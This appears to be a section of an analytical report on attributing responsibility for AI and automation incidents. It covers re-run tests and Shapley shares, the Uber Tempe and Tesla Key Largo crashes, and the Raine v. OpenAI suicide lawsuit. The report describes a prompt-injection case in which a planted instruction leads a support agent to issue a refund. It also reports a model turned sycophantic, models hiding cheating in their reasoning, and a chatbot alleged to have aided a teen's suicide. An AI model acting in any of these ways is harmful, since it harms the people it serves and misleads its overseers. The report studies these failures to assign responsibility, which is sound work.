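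*Design documents and permissions* show what each party agreed to do and what the system could do. Sidhu and colleagues propose preserving records of safeguards, risk assumptions and approvals, because these can reveal gaps in oversight that do not appear in technical logs. But documents describe intentions, which may not match how the system was actually set up. In four test incidents that Anthropic reviewed, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

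*Comparison with other models or deployments* helps separate the developer's part from the deployer's. If the same model also cancels whole days at other clinics, the developer is more likely to be responsible. If only one clinic has the problem, the cause is more likely to be that clinic's set-up. Comparison often identifies the responsible party without showing what went wrong. According to Ezell and colleagues, an OpenAI update in April 2025 made the GPT-4o model excessively flattering, but even OpenAI could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined badly.

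Comparisons also mislead when investigators ignore how common a condition is. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) examined 9,199 successful attacks on agents in a collection of safety tests. In 84.9 percent of these attacks, the malicious content arrived in a response from a software service. About 84.6 percent of the test tasks delivered the attack that way, so the figure for successful attacks is not evidence that agents trust such services too much.

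*Statements by the parties* can explain decisions that left no other trace, but every party has an interest in the outcome. An admission that damages the speaker deserves more weight than a denial. *Statements by the model* include its reasoning traces, which sometimes contain a false assumption or an explicit plan to cheat. Ezell and colleagues warn that a trace does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, and that developers who penalise a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. An explanation that a model gives after the incident is even weaker evidence, because it is new text written in response to a new question.

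*Findings made under legal powers* come from courts, regulators and official accident investigators, who can demand documents and question witnesses. These bodies may have a different purpose from someone attributing an incident. The Air Canada tribunal settled the amount of a fare by adverse inference, and an indictment contains only what prosecutors believe they can prove. The value of such a finding depends on the technical evidence the body examined.

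### Re-run tests

A *re-run test* runs the same model again from a point in the incident, with one condition changed. It comes closer than any other class to observing what would have happened otherwise, which is the question in the but-for test.

Reading the transcript is a poor way to find the cause of an incident, because it shows what came before the harm but not which parts mattered. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the purchase, decides to refund it, makes the payment and writes a polite confirmation. The decisive step was the agent's choice to issue the refund, although the payment that followed looks like the cause. Shah cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best AI judges identified the decisive step from the transcript only about 14 percent of the time.

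Newer models are often good at finding a repair, which is a slightly different task. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) asked 13 models to read 62 failed runs and propose one replacement action for each, then tested the replacements. The highest-scoring model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. None of the models found a working repair for five of the failures.

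To run a test, the investigator restores the system to its state before the chosen step, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. The change might be a different action, a different reply from a tool, an edited conversation or another model. Swapping the model tests the developer's contribution, and changing the permissions tests the deployer's. A model can act differently each time, so the investigator has to repeat the test many times and compare how often the harm occurs with and without the change.

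A control is also necessary, because agents sometimes succeed simply by getting a second try. Canale and Soulis replay the agent's original action through the same procedure and subtract its success rate, as a drug trial does with a placebo.

Restoring the original state is harder than it sounds because a snapshot can omit something that affects the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of a simulated system in 24 different states, with a fixed script in place of a model, and restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tools failed at random 5 percent of the time, and in 20 states when they failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots had omitted the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved that as well, every copy matched the original. Comparing the copies only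 with one another would not have revealed the error.

An investigator may be unable to repeat an incident exactly if the model runs on a company's servers. Shah notes that the output of such models varies even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Rerunning the incident with real tools could also cancel 38 real appointments again, so the investigator needs a realistic copy of the diary.

Finally, as Canale and Soulis note about their own scores, a change that prevents the harm does not necessarily identify its cause. Unplugging the clinic's router would have saved Tuesday's appointments, but the router was not at fault. The investigator should therefore consider only changes that a party could reasonably have been expected to make.

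### Confidence levels

The security company Sophos publishes its definitions in Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*. It reserves high confidence for judgements that rest on consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources, with few gaps or assumptions and little potential for deception. For AI incidents, the three levels could require the following:

| Level | Requirements |
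|---|---|
| High | Largely complete system records, which no interested party could have altered unnoticed; agreement between at least two evidence classes, including either a controlled re-run test or an official technical investigation; evidence against every plausible rival explanation |
| Moderate | Credible evidence from at least two classes, including records, documents or official findings; some important gap, such as an untested rival explanation or records that an interested party selected |
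| Low | Evidence from a single class, or mainly from the parties' statements and press reports; several gaps or untested rivals |

An attribution that falls below the low level should be reported as "undetermined". Two classes of evidence count separately only if they are independent, so a news article that repeats a company's press release counts as the company's statement.

Each claim about an incident gets its own confidence level, because one incident can involve several claims. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal's finding and the employee's admission about "misleading words" support moderate confidence that the chatbot's answer led to the purchase, but it is undetermined which party caused the wrong answer.

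### From test results to a finding

Suppose an outside investigator copies the clinic's diary and submits the receptionist's request 200 times under each of four conditions. To remove the model's fault, she uses the developer's previous version, which usually asked for clarification. To remove the excessive permission, she lets the assistant cancel only one appointment at a time. It then has to work through the whole day to do the same damage, which it occasionally does. The figures are the share of re-runs that end in harm:

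| | Bulk cancelling allowed | One at a time only |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 80% | 10% |
| Previous model | 30% | 2% |

Out of every 100 runs under the actual conditions, 80 end in harm. Without the bulk permission only 10 do, so at least 70 of the 80 harmful runs would have ended safely. The probability that the permission was a but-for cause is therefore at least 70 out of 80, or 87.5 percent. With the previous model 30 runs end in harm, so the probability that the model's fault was a but-for cause is at least 50 out of 80, or 62.5 percent. The two figures add up to more than 100 percent because one harm can have several but-for causes. Both are valid only if the re-runs accurately reproduce the original event.

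The investigator can now write a seven-part finding for each party. The causal role is "but-for cause", "contributing factor" or "no role shown", and the probability uses the vocabulary of the American intelligence directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Each finding includes a date because the directive also tells analysts to explain how a judgement has changed since the last version.

| | The clinic | The developer |
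|---|---|---|
| Act or omission | Let the assistant cancel appointments in bulk | Released a model that acts on ambiguous requests without asking |
| Causal role | But-for cause | But-for cause |
| Probability | Very likely | Likely |
| Confidence | High | Moderate |
| Rival explanations | The diary's supplier switched the permission on; the settings log rules this out | Some other difference between the two model versions; untested |
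| Evidence custody | The diary's supplier holds the settings log and has released it | The developer holds the model's change log and has not released it |
| Date of revision | 2 June; no revision pending | 2 June; to revise if the developer releases the change log |

The 800 runs do not show how much the receptionist's wording contributed to the harm, because her request was the same in all of them. Clearer wording might have prevented nearly all the harm, and another set of re-runs could test that.

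### Degrees of responsibility

The table does not show which party contributed more. One measure of this is a cause's *degree of responsibility*, which Chockler and Halpern define in *Responsibility and Blame* as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. If a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so N is 0 and each of the winner's voters has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6.

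In the bakery example, the outcome would depend on the model's failure to detect the allergy only if someone first corrected the ingredient list. That failure and the faulty list therefore each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If either signal alone had been enough for the assistant to block a sale, both failures would have had degree 1. The idea is close to the NESS test. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares that test with the definition of cause behind the idea.

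An investigator who knows how the safeguards combine can calculate these degrees without re-runs. They are less useful for the clinic, where each factor changes the probability of harm rather than determining whether it occurs. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) adds that the degree suits comparisons between cases. To compare parties within one case, the paper uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result.

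### Shapley shares

To calculate Shapley shares, the investigator starts with neither factor present and adds them one at a time, in every possible order. A factor's share is the average increase in harm when it is added. The clinic has two factors and therefore two orders, both starting from 2 percent:

| Order | Model's fault adds | Permission adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fault first, then permission | 8 points (2 to 10) | 70 points (10 to 80) |
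| Permission first, then fault | 50 points (30 to 80) | 28 points (2 to 30) |
| Average | 29 points | 49 points |

The shares add up to 78 points, the whole increase from 2 to 80 percent. The remaining 2 points are the risk when neither factor is present.

Considering what each factor does alone gives the same result. The fault alone adds 8 points and the permission alone adds 28. The other 42 points appear only when both are present, and the Shapley value gives each factor half of them. This equal division is a convention that no experiment could confirm. As *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) explains, the argument for it is that the Shapley value is the only division with certain desirable properties. For example, the shares must add up to the total, and two factors with identical effects must receive equal shares.

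*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the calculation to two self-driving cars that collide at a snowy junction because neither brakes. If both had braked, one would have failed to stop 20 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, leaving a 12 percent chance of a crash. The calculation divides this 88-point reduction between the cars, giving 64 points to the one that could stop more reliably and 24 to the other. Neither car braked, but the first receives the larger share because its braking would have done more to prevent the crash.

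### Why a larger share does not mean more blame

The two cars illustrate why Shapley shares of this kind measure causal effect but do not determine blame. Mu and Najib do not claim to have formalised moral responsibility. Blame also depends on what a party knew or should have known. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The doctor may have degree of responsibility 1 for the death, but perhaps deserves no blame if he did not know that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure.

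Friedenberg and Halpern's formula also accounts for the cost of acting differently. An agent's blame is how much its action raised the probability of harm compared with an alternative, reduced according to how much more the alternative would have cost. They judge the probabilities by the agent's beliefs or, where those are unacceptable, by the beliefs the agent ought to have had, so a drunk driver who thought it was safe to drive does not escape blame.

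These considerations could reverse the order of the parties in the clinic case. If the developer released the model despite dozens of complaints about the fault, and the manager followed a set-up guide that recommended the bulk permission, most people would blame the developer more than the clinic, although the developer's share is 29 points and the clinic's is 49.

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that Shapley-based methods tend to put the most blame on whoever contributes most to a task. They propose judging each party by the knowledge it should have had. Under their rules, if an AI system fails to refer a case to a human reviewer, the designer of the referral mechanism shares responsibility for the bad outcome even when the reviewer would have made the same mistake. This is a sensible rule for blame, but a referral would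 not have changed the outcome in that case. Their objection is a good reason to assess blame and causation separately, and to use Shapley shares only for causation.

### Do the numbers suggest false precision?

A figure such as "49 points" may look more exact than any investigation can be. Random variation is the smaller problem. With 200 re-runs per condition, each share has a margin of error of about 5 points. The 20-point gap between the shares has a margin of about 8, so random variation is unlikely to have changed which share is larger. More re-runs would reduce these margins.

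The investigator's choices matter more. She compared the bulk permission with permission to cancel one appointment at a time. If she had instead compared it with permission only to suggest cancellations, the harm would have been impossible without the excessive permission, and the shares would be 25 for the fault and 55 for the permission. Including the receptionist's wording as a third factor would also change the shares. More re-runs cannot settle which comparison is right, because that depends on what the clinic should have done.

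This is a serious objection to publishing the shares alone or turning them into percentages of the damages, but a weaker one to calculating them. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) concedes that a responsibility value may have no meaning in itself but can still rank causes by relevance. In the clinic case, the permission ranks first under both comparisons. An investigator who wrote that the harm was "mainly due to the clinic" would be relying on the same choices without disclosing them. If she instead publishes the four measured rates and the comparison she chose, the clinic can dispute that choice and redo the calculation.

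The criticism would fully apply to shares calculated from guessed rates. If nobody has run the tests, a finding should include each party's causal role but no shares.

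## Two fatal crashes: Uber in Tempe and Tesla in Key Largo

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on drove straight through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In both cars, the person in the driver's seat had been looking down. Federal investigators listed the causes of the Tempe crash without assigning anyone a share of the blame. A Miami jury had to divide the fault for the Key Largo crash into percentages, which helped determine how much Tesla owes.

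Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the driving system in the Tempe car and was testing it, so the group was both developer and deployer. Its employee Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Her role was closest to a user's, although Uber trained and supervised her. In Key Largo, Tesla was the developer, and George McGee, the driver, was the user.

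### The last six seconds in Tempe

The fullest account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at 44 mph when its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then labelled her as follows:

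| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
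| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

To predict where an object would go, the software combined its earlier positions with the usual behaviour of that type of object. But whenever the label changed, it discarded the earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily from left to right as a series of new objects, none of which it recognised as crossing the road. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and even that label might not have been enough, because Uber had not programmed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

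The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to wait one second before braking. Uber added this pause, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the pause began. Once the pause ended, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and start to slow the car gently, even though harder braking would reduce the force of the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

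The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber designed its system to switch this off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

Several organisations later examined what would have happened under other conditions. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its own braking system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. According to the NTSB, the pedestrian braking also worked only up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the brakes would have come on. A track test is better evidence. Thatcham Research in Britain drove a standard XC90 at the crash speed towards a dummy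 pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

Uber also ran a simulation with its September 2018 software, which braked in time. By then Uber had changed both how the software predicted paths and how it braked, so the simulation does not show which change would have saved Herzberg.

### The operator and her employer

A camera facing Vasquez showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the system's status, but the tablet recorded no interaction. Her phone was outside the camera's view, so the finding that she was watching it is an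 inference from the gaze video and the streaming records. The inference is strong, and it is a good example of system records outweighing a party's statement.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Investigators who visited the site at night found it much brighter than it looks in the car's video, where she emerges from the dark only about two seconds before impact. In a police test, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a stand-in from 637 feet away, though that officer, unlike Vasquez, was looking for a pedestrian.

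Uber had made such lapses more likely. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and its supervisors rarely reviewed the camera footage. When they did, usually after a report, they found violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked footage of Vasquez. She had completed the same route 73 times. The NTSB attributes her distraction to *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to pay less attention to a system that rarely fails.

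Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) adds that company leaders urged operators to "crush miles". Five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives and lawyers, asking them to put a second operator back in each car. Uber told the magazine that cost was not a factor in removing the second operator.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. Arizona did not require companies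 to apply for permission or submit a safety plan if they tested with a person in the car.

According to the NTSB's evidence, an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death or made the impact less severe. Volvo's braking system would probably have done the same, even with Vasquez looking down. The operator's inattention and the absence of that braking could therefore both be but-for causes. The term "probable cause" singles out one of them, so it doesn't separate but-for causes from contributing factors.

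The forensic website Visual Expert argues that the conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own analysis, which emphasised how much worse people perform when supervising a self-driving car than when driving. This is a reasonable objection to ranking Vasquez's failure first among the causes, but her failure is still one of them. A mistake can be necessary for the harm even if an employer could have foreseen it and had a duty to prevent it.

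The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Its report could therefore name a regulator and the pedestrian who was killed among the causes without making either liable for damages.

### The prosecution

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The county attorney's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so it sent the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. The Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a March letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. The NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture eight months after her letter. Polk also warned that the collision video probably did not depict events accurately, and recommended that an expert analyse what the person in the driver's seat would have seen.

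The case then went back to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, and no jury ever compared the company's responsibility for the crash with Vasquez's.

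Vasquez's position resembles the moral crumple zone that Porter and colleagues describe, in which a person takes the blame for a whole system's failure. The fit is imperfect because she could have stayed off her phone, as the rules required. But Uber's safety plan also depended on operators staying attentive for hours while watching a machine that rarely fails, which may not be feasible.

### A finding for Tempe

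In the form set out in the method above, the main findings are:

| | Vasquez | Uber | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act or omission | Looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds | Disabled Volvo's emergency braking without an equal replacement | Did not review Uber's safety plans before testing |
| Causal role | But-for cause | But-for cause | Contributing factor |
| Probability | Likely | Very likely | Roughly even chance |
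| Confidence | Moderate | High | Low |
| Rival explanations | An attentive supervisor would still have reacted too late; untested on this road | Volvo's system would have failed at that speed, or because of radar interference; the track test and Uber's later fix count against this | Uber would have passed a review and changed nothing; untested |
| Evidence custody | Uber and the video service; investigators obtained the records | Uber and Volvo; investigators obtained the records | Public record |
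| Date of revision | 5 December 2026; no revision pending | 5 December 2026; no revision pending | 5 December 2026; no revision pending |

The evidence against Uber warrants high confidence because investigators did not have to rely on the company's word. Police seized a memory card from the car before dawn, and the NTSB checked Uber's records of the car's movements against data from Volvo's modules. The problems Uber cited for disabling the car's automatic braking were real, but its engineers later solved them by changing the radar frequency and working with Volvo to set which braking commands took priority.

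There is therefore a stronger case that Uber's decision was a but-for cause of the crash than that Vasquez's inattention was, although the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause.

### What each side argued about Key Largo

McGee was driving his Model S at about 62 mph when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The car passed a caution light and a stop sign, then hit the couple and their parked SUV. McGee pleaded no contest to careless driving. The Miami Herald reported that he had reached an earlier agreement with the plaintiffs, so Tesla was the only defendant at trial.

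The plaintiffs accepted that McGee was negligent but argued that Tesla had encouraged his negligence. Their lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told jurors that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers about a system that only assists them, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*. The plaintiffs also faulted Tesla for letting drivers use the system away from highways. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

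Tesla replied that McGee alone was responsible. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed, and Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

Tesla asked what the car could have done in the last seconds with the driver pressing the accelerator, while the plaintiffs asked what McGee would have done earlier if Autopilot had refused to work on that road or if Tesla had described it more modestly. Tesla could be right about the last seconds and still have contributed to the crash.

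The plaintiffs' question is also harder to test. An investigator can rerun software under new conditions, but she can't observe how McGee would have acted that night without Autopilot. She could compare how often drivers look away with and without such a system, which would show whether Autopilot raises the risk in general, but not whether it did so that night.

The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* summarises the verdict as a finding that Tesla's technology enabled McGee to take his eyes off the road and then failed to warn him that the road was ending.

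### From 33 percent to $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. CarPro reports the full compensatory awards as $59 million for Benavides's family and $70 million for Angulo. Under Florida law, Tesla owes only its own share of these, but it owes all of the punitive damages:

| | Jury's award | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family, compensatory | $59 million | $19.5 million |
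| Angulo, compensatory | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | About $243 million |

Each percentage point of responsibility was therefore worth $1.29 million. If the jury had assigned Tesla only 10 percent but awarded the same punitive damages, the company would still owe about $213 million. The punitive award depended instead on whether Tesla had been grossly negligent. Jurors heard that this meant conduct so reckless that it showed "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives, safety or rights, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025).

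The 33 percent is the jurors' judgement of Tesla's relative fault, and they published no calculation that anyone could check. It is not the probability that Tesla contributed to the crash, since the jury had to find that it did before giving it a share. Nor is it a Shapley share, because nobody measured how often the harm would occur with and without each factor.

The percentages also had to add up to 100, so a larger share for McGee meant a smaller one for Tesla. Causal findings don't have this constraint, as the clinic example showed, because finding that one party contributed to an incident doesn't reduce another party's contribution. McGee and Tesla together received the whole 100 percent, which left no share for any contribution from the road's design or from regulators.

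### The rulings after trial and the appeal

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict. She refused in a decision released on 20 February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). She also rejected Tesla's argument that jurors should not have heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Electrek (2026) notes that the company had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement.

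Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court, where several groups filed briefs supporting the company on 9 July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla has no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

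The foundation confuses a party's share of the fault with whether that party acted recklessly. A party can be reckless with a third of the fault or merely careless with most of it. The foundation's better argument is that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, which doesn't depend on how the fault was divided.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The effect of that limit depends on whether the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages or the full amount. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would cut the punitive award by more than a third, while three times the full amount is $387 million, which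 would not reduce it.

### The missing crash data

In Tempe, police officers told Uber's representatives at the scene that altering the car's recordings would be a crime. In Key Largo, Tesla controlled much of the evidence. Shortly after the crash, the Model S sent a package of video and sensor data to the company's servers. Tesla later said it did not have this data. The plaintiffs hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovered it from a chip in the car's Autopilot computer. Tesla then acknowledged that a copy had been on its servers all along, the *Washington Post* reported in August 2025. A Tesla lawyer told the newspaper that the company had made a mistake and had not tried to hide anything.

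The recovered data helped the plaintiffs show what Autopilot had detected before the crash and argue that it should have warned McGee. The copy from the car is better evidence than a copy from Tesla would have been, because Tesla did not select it. Tesla's handling of the data also affects how far an investigator should trust the company when it says that some other record doesn't exist. Its conduct has no bearing on the cause of the crash, since a company can mishandle the records of an accident it did not cause.

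The findings for Key Largo are:

| | McGee | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Act or omission | Drove at 62 mph without watching the road | Let Autopilot operate on an unsuitable road without an effective warning |
| Causal role | But-for cause | Contributing factor |
| Probability | Almost certain | Likely |
| Confidence | Moderate | Moderate |
| Rival explanations | None that either side pressed | McGee would have reached for his phone in any car; untested |
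| Evidence custody | Tesla; the plaintiffs' expert recovered a copy from the car | Tesla; the plaintiffs' expert recovered a copy from the car |
| Date of revision | 5 December 2026; no revision pending | 5 December 2026; to revise if the appeal leads to a new trial or more data |

Confidence is moderate even for McGee's part, which he admitted, because the attribution relies on a jury verdict rather than a controlled re-run test or an official technical investigation. Tesla's role is classed as a "contributing factor" because the evidence supports the claim that Autopilot made McGee's lapse more likely, but not the claim that he would probably have watched the road without it.

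### The European Union's answer to the custody problem

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is meant to stop companies from benefiting from being the ones who hold the evidence. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Injured people must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but two of the directive's articles make this easier.

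Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a file that only the defendant's engineers can read. Defendants can seek evidence from claimants in a similar way.

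Article 10 tells courts when to presume what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

- The court presumes a *defect* if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- It presumes a *causal link* if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
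- It presumes *either or both* if technical complexity, for example, makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. If a carmaker in Tesla's position refused to hand over crash data, the court would presume the car was defective, but the refusal alone would not establish that the defect caused the crash.

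The directive also treats shared responsibility differently from Florida law. Article 13 does not let a manufacturer reduce its liability because a third party, such as a careless driver, helped cause the damage. A manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victims full compensation whether its share of the responsibility was 33 percent or 60, and could then try to recover part of that compensation from the driver under national law.

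These rules will help claimants more than they help investigators. Like the adverse inference against Air Canada, a presumption of defect does not show what happened, so it should not raise the confidence level of a causal finding. Article 9 also covers only evidence the defendant has. If a company wrongly tells the court that it has no data, the claimant may still need an expert to recover the data from the car.

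## A chatbot and a user's suicide: Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, are suing OpenAI, the chatbot's developer and deployer. If ChatGPT contributed to his death, which the parties dispute, it did so through Adam's own act, whereas in the Tempe and Key Largo cases a car struck the victims.

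### The parents' allegations

Raine's parents filed the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. According to the complaint, Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that the chatbot gave him information about methods and offered to draft a farewell note. They also allege that when he wrote of leaving a sign of his plans so that someone would stop him, the chatbot urged him not to.

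The parents blame the design of GPT-4o, the model their son was using. It stored personal details by default, imitated human empathy, tended to flatter users and invited them to keep talking. They argue that these features made him dependent on it. They also point out that ChatGPT would refuse requests for the text of copyrighted books, but OpenAI had not set it to end conversations about self-harm.

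They also argue that the safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on OpenAI's single-prompt test of requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5 percent when the test was a conversation of several turns. The two tests may have used different requests, so length may not explain the whole gap. Speaking about ChatGPT in general, not Raine's conversations, an OpenAI spokesperson said that safeguards can become "less reliable in long interactions", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

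The parents' *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, alleges that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules on self-harm. From July 2022 its guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse such content. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. It instructed ChatGPT to offer crisis resources and let users feel heard, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on risky situations, which still barred the model from encouraging or enabling it.

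The parents connect these changes with their son's growing use of ChatGPT, from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours in March 2025. The timing is weak evidence because worsening distress could also explain the increase. The parents say the chatbot began discussing methods in January, so the February revision cannot have started those discussions. The 2024 change is a more plausible cause, but an investigator would need training records to find out whether and when the written rule changed the model's behaviour.

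In *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*, Harrison Dupré quotes the family's side as expecting to prove that OpenAI made its safety decisions "with full knowledge that they would lead to innocent deaths". Even if the parents prove this allegation about fault, they will still have to show that the decisions contributed to this particular death.

### OpenAI's answer and the "misuse" defence

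OpenAI responded on 25 November 2025 that a full reading of the chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company cites messages in which Raine described recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used the chatbot. His parents' amended complaint includes a similar message, in which he said the thoughts began at about age 11. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. In his last weeks, he told the chatbot that he had repeatedly reached out to people, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

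OpenAI also argues that Raine broke its rules, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology* (Booth, 2025) reports that, to the extent that the death had any "cause", OpenAI attributes it to his misuse of the system. In the fuller wording quoted by PC Gamer, OpenAI says that "unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part".

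Even if Raine breached the terms of use, OpenAI's design may still have contributed to his death. Under the NESS test, a user's act and a failed safeguard can both be causes of the same death, and the words "in part" allow for that. The breach is more relevant to fault, but OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refer suicidal users to helplines, so it clearly foresaw that some users would raise the subject, which weakens its argument. The company would have a stronger argument if it could show that Raine deliberately got around working safeguards. A court would then have to decide how much to expect of a 16-year-old in crisis, the kind of user those safeguards are meant to protect.

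OpenAI makes a related argument in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This would be harder to argue about Raine, who had told the chatbot about his intentions.

### The litigation in 2026

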